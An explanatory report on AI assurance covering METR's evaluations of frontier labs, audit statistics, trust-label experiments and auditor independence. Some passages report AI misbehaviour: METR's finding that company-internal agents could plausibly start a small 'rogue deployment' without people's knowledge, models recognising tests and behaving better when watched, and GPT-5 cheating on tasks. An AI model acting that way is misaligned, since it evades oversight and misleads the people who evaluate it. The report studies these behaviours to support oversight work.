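METR (2026) could query Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before Anthropic released it in September. METR used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not check whether Anthropic was complying with its own risk thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also had the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

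METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered companies rather than single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to other confidential information. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

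The companies had no right to approve that report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any of them could have withdrawn silently, and each could redact its own information. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, too. Readers therefore can't take the absence of criticism of a particular company as a good sign.

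In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review done under the earlier terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

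A deeper assessment followed in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed what it could not discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The November assessment looks closer to level two than level one, so the January verdict on current practice may already be out of date for at least one company. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot see most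 of the evidence behind it.

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A company could meet that deadline with an audit at any of the four levels. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

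### Trials with ordinary AI systems

Most organisations that need an audit are more like the retailer than a frontier developer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for them. An outside assessor interviews everyone with a stake in the system, from the leaders who commissioned it to the people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each stage gets separate grades for how the team worked and for what it produced. The assessor also grades the system as a whole, and one possible grade is that they did not have enough access to judge.

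The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. The first, which a large private firm had already abandoned, labelled business documents. In four interviews, the researchers learned that managers had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool would work. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One of its future users wanted to know how it would affect people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

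A technical test would probably have missed both problems, which is good evidence that interviews are worth doing. But the researchers did not examine either system's data, performance or documents, so they left half of their method untested. They also did not speak to anyone in need of housing. Six experts thought the procedure was sound and usable, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation. One of them, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom" any organisation the lawyer had worked with submitting to it. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the research.

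In 2025, Singapore ran a larger trial, the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation and the country's digital regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular application, so they had to create their own. They often had to check the steps in between as well as the final output. Many used another AI model to mark the answers, which worked only if people checked the marking. The pilot produced useful lessons about how to test, but it was not designed to measure whether testing made the applications safer.

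### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose an auditor picks 300 CVs at random from the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, and the screener wrongly rejects none of them. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a screener wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants, its chance of getting through 299 tests without an error is 0.99^299, or 4.95%, and the chance is lower if its error rate is higher. An auditor who finds no errors in 299 tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

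As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests. If one test fails, the auditor needs 473 tests instead of 299 to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

The claim is weaker than it may sound. An error rate of 0.8% would still mean 40 wrong rejections among 5,000 qualified applicants. If only 30 of the 300 CVs came from disabled applicants, the auditor could conclude only that the error rate for that group is below about 9.5%. The tests must also be independent, because the auditor would learn little more from 300 near-copies of one CV than from a single CV.

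The claim lapses when the provider updates the screener, because the auditor tested a different version. It can also lapse when the mix of applicants changes, even if the screener doesn't. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants with long career gaps and nobody else. If 2% of qualified applicants have such gaps, the overall error rate is 0.4%, and the auditor's claim is true. If the retailer then advertises a scheme for people returning to work and the share with gaps rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 6%.

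Some more capable models can recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. If a model recognises 270 of the 300 tests, the auditor can learn about its ordinary behaviour only from the other 30. The auditor can claim only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, and doesn't know which 30 tests those are. If the model recognises every test, the auditor learns nothing about its ordinary behaviour, however many tests they run.

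Deeper access can help auditors judge whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped to establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the test results were not misleading. That confidence depends on OpenAI's honesty and on the model's written reasoning reflecting how it reaches its answers.

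### Keeping an audit up to date

Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring to replace audit reports that go out of date within weeks. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop a level if one of them no longer held. For example, the screener's certificate might cover version 4 and a pool of applicants in which no more than 5% have long career gaps. The certificate would then be suspended when the return-to-work scheme pushed that share above 5%.

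Software can already detect that a developer has changed a model by comparing the model's outputs over time. But it cannot determine whether the change matters, and auditors have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Sensitive tests also raise false alarms by chance. If the retailer checks its pass rates every day with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, it will get about 18 a year. A less sensitive test would produce fewer, but it might miss a gradual decline.

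Monitoring can also miss the errors that matter most. Software can show that the screener is rejecting more people with career gaps, but someone has to read their CVs to find out whether they were qualified. Keeping the 1% claim current would take about 300 newly judged CVs for every version of the screener. A provider that updates its screener every week would need 15,600 a year. At ten minutes each, that is 2,600 hours of work, or about a year and a half for one full-time recruiter.

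## Do assurance mechanisms make people trust AI, and is that trust deserved?

Few job applicants will ever read the audit report on a CV screener. If they hear about the audit at all, it will probably be through a label on the application page. Most people say that such safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI, but labels raised trust a good deal in some experiments and not at all in others. Most of these experiments cannot show whether people are right to trust the labelled systems, because the researchers invented them.

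### What people say would reassure them

In the Melbourne survey, run from November 2024 to January 2025, Gillespie and colleagues asked 48,340 people whether each of eight safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average 83% agreed, ranging from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria.

| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Agree |
|---|---|
| people can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
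| someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| organisations using it train employees in responsible and safe use | 84% |
| people can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| it adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
| it is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| an independent third party assures it | 74% |

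Human oversight, international standards and third-party audit are each listed separately, but responsible AI policies are grouped with laws and regulations, so we can't tell from the 84% how much a company's own policy would reassure anyone.

In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, average agreement rose from 72% to 80%, with increases in every country. People there also saw more risk in AI than before, which may be why they wanted more reassurance.

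These figures are good evidence that people like safeguards but weak evidence that safeguards change what they trust. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the 83% includes people who only "somewhat" agreed. Seven of the eight items scored between 82% and 86%, although they range from staff training to a right to opt out, so many respondents may have approved of anything that sounded responsible. There was also no comparison group. To measure the effect of a certificate, researchers have to show some people a system with one and other people the same system without it.

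KPMG, which helped fund and publish the survey, sells assurance services. But the university team says it worked independently, and the service KPMG sells came last, so there is little sign that the firm's interest affected this result.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of trust in AI combined confidence in the organisations that develop and use it with a belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. But trusting AI could instead lead people to assume that the safeguards are adequate. Few respondents can have judged the safeguards on their merits, because 83% did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country.

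### Experiments with labels

The experiments closest to the retailer's case are in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). Participants imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI system, MyJob, would decide whether to invite them for an interview. Some saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what the label meant, and others saw no label. Everyone then rated the system on seven-point scales.

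| Experiment | Participants | Label | Gain in trust in the system's competence | Gain in intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | 0.95 points | 1.10 points |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | (the same 232) | Listing seven criteria | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Listing seven criteria | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The third experiment gives the best estimate because its British sample roughly matched the population by gender, age and ethnicity. For the first two, the researchers recruited people through social media and direct messages, and ended up mostly with graduates living in Germany. In the British sample, the same label had less than a third of its earlier effect. It still raised trust in the system's competence by about 0.66 standard deviations and intention to use it by about 0.43, which is a lot for a small picture and a paragraph of text. The effect was about the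 same for the half of participants who rated a music recommender instead of a hiring tool.

In the third experiment, the label also raised ratings of the system's goodwill and integrity by 0.94 points, on questions that included whether "MyJob cares about my well-being". A certificate can't show that software cares about anyone, so the label seems to have given people a good general impression of the system as well as giving them information about its competence.

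*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a real label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, on hypothetical uses of AI. In a survey of 302 people, the label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, especially in high-stakes uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis. Interviews with 12 people showed that labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the AI performs. The interviewees' caution about performance was reasonable, because the label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, keeping the service running and fair treatment of users. A CV screener could meet most of them and still choose candidates badly.

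*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), however, tested several kinds of seal and found that they generally made no difference to people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they also understood these seals least.

### A robo-adviser and €100,000

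People may say they trust a system but not rely on it, or rely on it without saying they trust it. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany both how much they trusted a financial adviser and how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance they would let it invest. One group had an AI adviser with no certificate. A second had the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars. A third had the adviser with formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would always respect the client's appetite for risk. A fourth had a certified human adviser.

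| | AI, no certificate | AI, certified | AI, formally verified | Human, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust was marginally lower for the certified and verified AI advisers, and investment was higher, but neither difference between the three AI groups was statistically significant (p = 0.52 for trust and 0.54 for investment). A test better suited to the uneven spread of investments also showed no significant difference (p = 0.42). The paper's title raises the possibility that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but the data don't support this, or the idea that proof led people to invest more without raising the trust they reported. Individuals who trusted their adviser more also invested more,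 and trust accounted for 24% of the variation in the amount invested.

The one clear effect of the certificate and the proof was that people felt they understood the adviser better. They rated their understanding at 2.95 out of 5 with no certificate, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof. This confidence is a little worrying, because hardly any of them could have followed such a proof.

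Results affected trust much more than credentials did. Participants' trust changed substantially when Tausch and colleagues told them that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year. Judging an adviser by its results is sensible up to a point, but the researchers attributed the loss partly to the market, and a good adviser can lose money when the market falls.

### Why the results differ

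Small samples probably don't explain the robo-adviser result. With about 130 people in each group, Tausch and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect on trust as large as the one de Almeida and colleagues found in Britain.

The wording is a more likely explanation. De Almeida's British participants read that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants with the certified robo-adviser read that an outside body had tested it, but also that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Those with the verified adviser read a similar warning about its working processes. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of wording directly, but the warning would be fair for many certificates, including those for ISO/IEC 42001. If the warning cancelled the effect, a label that is honest about this limit may persuade fewer people than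 one that leaves it out.

The comparison groups also differed. In de Almeida's third experiment, the comparison group read that some AI systems had been certified and that this one "has not received a certification label". Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect lower trust in the uncertified system rather than higher trust in the certified one. In the robo-adviser experiment, the comparison group read nothing about certification, so they had no reason to trust the adviser less for lacking it.

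The issuer also matters. In an online experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues covering four kinds of AI decision, consumers seemed to approve more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones, and Scharowski's interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. This may help explain why third-party assurance came last in the Melbourne survey. The question did not name the third party, so respondents may have pictured a consumer group, a regulator or a firm they had never heard of. Distrust of the issuer is a less convincing explanation for the robo-adviser result, because TÜV is a familiar name in Germany.

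Tausch and colleagues also mention a "trust tipping point", beyond which a label adds nothing because people already trust the product enough. That might apply to a well-known bank's app. It fits their own experiment less well, since people who saw no certificate gave the adviser an average of only 3.16 out of 5.

### What people make of a missing label

Labelling one system can make people rate an unlabelled one lower. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues had everyone rate two systems, such as MyJob and a tool for university admissions. Some participants saw a label on only one of them, and others saw no labels. Those who saw a label rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among the others, and their intention to use it at 3.03, compared with 3.32. Each difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation. This result is less secure than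 the main one because the researchers varied the order of the two systems, and it is unclear from the paper whether everyone saw the label before rating the unlabelled system.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that people did not treat a missing label as a sign of low trustworthiness. In the study, 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had none. Participants trusted green products most and red ones least, and were willing to pay more for a better colour. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. The label did not affect their opinion of the brand.

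Pfeuffer reports Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. For trust the factor was about 10²³¹, which leaves no real doubt that the colours had an effect but does not measure its size. Each participant saw all three colours within a few minutes, which made the colours easy to compare and probably exaggerated their effect.

The two findings are compatible because De Almeida's participants knew that the unlabelled system had no certificate, while Pfeuffer's only saw a fridge without a label. Most people on a real website would be like Pfeuffer's participants. A manufacturer that expected a red label would then do better to show none, because people would treat its product as average. Pfeuffer therefore argues that labels with several levels should be compulsory.

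How far a missing label should lower trust depends on how many providers apply for one. In the earlier example of a strict audit, 600 of 1,000 hiring tools are sound. If every provider applies, a tool without a label has failed the audit, and the chance that it is sound is only 8%. If a random quarter of providers apply, about 153 tools get the label. Of the remaining 847, about 457 are sound, or 54%. That is close to the 60% for all tools, so a retailer that knew this should trust an unlabelled tool only slightly less. While certificates are rare, a drop in trust like the one de Almeida and colleagues found could penalise small providers that cannot yet afford an audit.

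### Does trust become better calibrated?

A label improves calibration if it leads people to trust good systems more and bad systems less. The label experiments cannot test this, because their systems had no real quality to compare with people's trust. Pfeuffer paired labels and products at random, so a fridge with a green label was no more trustworthy than one with a red label. De Almeida's MyJob was fictional and had never been audited. Participants reasonably believed the labels, since they had no reason to doubt them. The experiments show that a label can persuade people, but it would presumably persuade them just as well if the audit behind it were worthless.

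In the earlier example, passing the strict audit justified 93% confidence that a hiring tool was sound, and passing the lax one justified 64%. Suppose an applicant who sees a label becomes 80% confident that the tool is sound. That is too little trust if the audit was strict and too much if it was lax, and the applicant cannot tell which it was.

People can also misread an accurate label. Tausch and colleagues cite 1999 research on WebTrust, a seal that covered online shops' business practices and security. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, which the seal did not cover. An applicant could similarly read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as approval of the CV screener itself. Human oversight can give people false reassurance too, as it did in Yan's experiment.

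Erlei and colleagues ran the best test of calibration, using an experimental market with good and bad AI systems. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions each, judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for correct answers and learned after every decision whether it was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%.

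Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing but would fail in use. The score was much like a real certificate, which rules out some bad systems but not all of them.

When three of the ten systems were bad, the scores cut participants' odds of picking a bad one by about 90%, and participants got roughly one more answer right in every ten. When six were bad, the scores cut the odds by 60% and the gain in correct answers was slightly smaller. When nine were bad, including three of the four with high scores, the scores still cut the odds by 55%, but there was no significant gain in correct answers.

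However, the scores did not significantly change how often people used AI. The table compares the choices available with what participants did. The researchers expected people to be correct about 55% of the time without AI, so anyone who wanted to earn the most should have used AI only when it could do better.

| Bad systems out of ten | AI's accuracy if chosen at random | AI's accuracy if chosen by high score | Decisions handed to AI |
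|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The last column combines people who saw the scores with people who did not. Participants rightly used AI less when bad systems were more common, but they did not adjust nearly enough. They made two-fifths of the decisions themselves when most systems were good, and handed a third to AI when nearly all were bad. The feedback after each decision did little to correct their estimates of how many systems were bad.

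Erlei and colleagues gave another 30 people full information in the market with nine bad systems. They could always identify the one good system, which was right 90% of the time, and almost never picked a bad one. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, and got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had handed over everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. The group was small, but the shortfall was too large to be explained by chance.

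An accurate label may therefore help people choose between AI systems more than it helps them decide whether to use AI at all. The retailer makes both choices, with much less feedback than Erlei's participants had. A label might persuade the applicants to apply, but they choose neither whether AI screens them nor which system does, so they can't switch to a better one if the label is wrong.

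## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

A label on a hiring tool reassures applicants only if they assume that the auditor assessed the tool honestly. But the company being audited usually pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting a fault and loses nothing by overlooking it unless someone else finds it later.

Two papers from 2022 shaped the debate about auditor independence in AI. In *Outsider Oversight*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits were unlikely to make AI companies accountable unless the institutions around the audits were carefully designed. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who worked on algorithmic audits or in related fields. They recommended that the law require independent audits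 against clear standards, that companies disclose the key findings, and that someone formally evaluate the auditors.

### How auditors lose their independence

Suppose the provider of the CV screener pays £30,000 a year for an audit. Knowing that strict competitors keep losing clients could be enough to make the auditor lenient, even without a bribe. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, by Short and Toffel, reviews research on auditors of company accounts, government programmes and factories. Auditors tend to be more lenient when the audited company pays them directly, when they have a long relationship with it or could sell it other services, when they face more competition, and when they have less training.

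Competition may not improve audits as it normally improves other services, because the company paying for the audit may not want a better one. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014) describes food suppliers that need a certificate and look for the cheapest one, which gives auditors a reason to check less.

An auditor that also sells advice to a client has more income to lose if it displeases that client. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts that Andersen's audits had not exposed. An AI auditor that designs a provider's bias test one year and audits the test the next has a similar conflict, because it would have to report faults in its own work.

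A company can also get a favourable report from an honest auditor by narrowing the audit's scope. The screener's provider might commission an audit of only the version for office jobs, and only for discrimination by sex. The report could be accurate, and the retailer could still buy a version for warehouse jobs that discriminates by ethnicity. The provider might also ask several auditors how they would measure discrimination, then hire the one whose method suits it best.

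Some contracts let the audited company block publication. If ten providers commission audits and the four that fail block publication, the public sees only the six passes. This can happen even when the auditor takes no fee. Under earlier terms between Anthropic and METR, Anthropic could block publication of METR's unpaid reviews. An unpaid evaluator also depends on the developer for future access.

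### Privacy seals and factory audits

TRUSTe was an American scheme that sold websites a seal for good privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with the seal to other popular sites, using a security company's automated tests for junk email, unwanted software and similar problems. Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without it. The seal was on 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of the others.

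Edelman's explanation is that untrustworthy sites had a lot to gain from a seal and could get one easily, because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a site to change anything. A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though the group was small enough that its better result could be due to chance. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so payment alone cannot explain TRUSTe's result. But BBBOnLine's checks were slow, it certified far fewer sites, and it eventually closed the scheme to new applicants.

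The tests covered some behaviour that TRUSTe's rules did not, and Edelman was on the security company's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But TRUSTe's later record supports Edelman's criticism. The FTC (2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

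*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, has more direct evidence on whether audit results depend on who pays. It analyses 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. Each factory was audited at least twice, so the analysis could allow for lasting differences between factories. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations when the brand that bought the goods paid, and 5.9, or 8% fewer, when the factory or its agent paid. They also recorded 4% fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before.

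Nobody assigned the payers at random, so other differences may account for some of the gap. But the data come from a single auditing company, so they don't cover what happens when factories shop around for a lenient one. The full effect of letting factories choose and pay their auditors could therefore be larger than 8%.

Independence does not guarantee a good audit. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand's auditors did not depend on the factories for their pay, and the brand could supervise them directly. Similarly, a retailer with the right skills might learn more by testing a CV screener itself than by relying on an audit the screener's provider bought.

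### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there must submit an audit every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, although no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

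The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other 233 plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

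Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the usual system. The table compares the auditors' readings with the rechecks.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit. Only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The auditors had apparently invented figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better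 auditors.

Pollution also fell at the plants in the reformed system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

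### What carries over to AI

AI auditors probably respond to incentives much as Gujarat's auditors did. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, since the pollution they reported jumped when that pay began.

A simple model shows how the changes work together. Let b be what a false pass is worth to the auditor, q the chance of a recheck, d the chance that a recheck exposes the false pass, and L what the auditor loses if it does. Honesty pays if:

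b < q × d × L

Suppose a false pass keeps a client worth £30,000, and an overseer rechecks 20% of audits. If a recheck always exposes a false pass, the auditor must stand to lose more than £150,000 when caught for the false pass to be unprofitable on average. If a recheck exposes only half of false passes, that figure rises to £300,000, which might be more than a small audit firm has. Assigning auditors at random reduces the gain from a false pass, because the provider can no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

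If the provider of a CV screener keeps a copy of the version the auditor tested, a second team can recheck the audit by running that copy on new CVs. The result would be less conclusive than a recheck in Gujarat, where both teams used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants. Two competent AI auditors may disagree because they chose different CVs or defined discrimination differently.

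Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do the same routine job, which took about a day per visit. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and each needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such complex cases. The largest difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that punished serious violations. An honest report on a discriminatory screener may change little if no buyer or regulator acts on it.

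### The PIP breast implants

An independent auditor can still miss a fraud if its task is too narrow. For years before the fraud was discovered in 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade gel. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP under European rules that let manufacturers choose and pay their certifier. TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015).

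French courts repeatedly disagreed about this defence. Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reports that one court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought too little gel from its only authorised supplier to fill the implants it made. The case involved more than 13,000 women, and the court ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In 2023 the same court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

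In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier has no general duty to monitor a manufacturer, but must do everything necessary when there are signs that a medical device may break the rules (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). Certifiers therefore have less reason to look for warning signs than to act on them.

The French rulings against TÜV concern its failure to check properly and do not establish that it went easy on PIP because PIP was paying. The case is therefore weaker evidence about fees than the Gujarat experiment. A randomly assigned inspector with the same narrow task might have missed the fraud too. Comparing PIP's purchases with its output would have taken little effort, and AI auditors can make similar comparisons. For example, if the screener's provider says it tested 50 releases on 2,000 CVs each, its logs should contain 100,000 test scores.

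### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to require auditors to disclose their financial ties, as Brundage and colleagues want for frontier AI auditors. Disclosure helps buyers who know how far to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, but most people don't. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help people estimate the value of jars of coins. Advisers who disclosed that they would earn more from high estimates exaggerated more than those who did not disclose it, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

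Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods, during which people cannot move between AI companies and auditors. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to please it now. But many people with the necessary expertise have worked at a frontier developer, and making them wait would shrink an already small pool of auditors. Audit firms might also have to pay more to attract people who could not then move quickly to a better-paid job at a developer.

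Rotation prevents auditors from getting too close to a client. The 4% difference in the factory audits suggests a modest benefit, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports when plants could choose the next auditor. Each change also means paying someone new to learn the system. Rotating individual auditors within a firm would cost less, but the firm would still want to keep the client.

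Assigning auditors through a third body and paying them from a pool would deal with the conflict of interest more directly. Companies could fund the pool through a levy based on their size. If a recheck costs as much as the original audit, rechecking one audit in five would add 20% to the cost of the scheme. Companies would lose the freedom to choose an auditor who knows their technology, and the body that assigns auditors could be lobbied. Companies that expect bad results would probably stay out of a voluntary pool. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

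They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The PCAOB, a non-profit, decides who may audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, investigates auditors and can fine them. The government would have the final say on the AI body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In the model above, this would raise both the chance of exposure and the auditor's loss.

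Under the PCAOB model, listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory auditor rotation in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. An AI overseer would also need inspectors who understand the technology and agreed standards for judging audits. Without legal powers, it could expel a lenient auditor from its scheme but could not stop companies from hiring that auditor.

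### Britain's plan for an audit profession

The UK government chose to start with auditors' skills. Its September 2025 roadmap counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap projected £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of this market.

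The roadmap identifies four barriers to their growth. Customers cannot easily judge the quality of assurance, and as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm, according to a World Privacy Forum report cited in the roadmap. Firms struggle to find people who understand AI, law and auditing. Companies withhold information that auditors need, often to protect trade secrets. And researchers have few places to develop new methods together.

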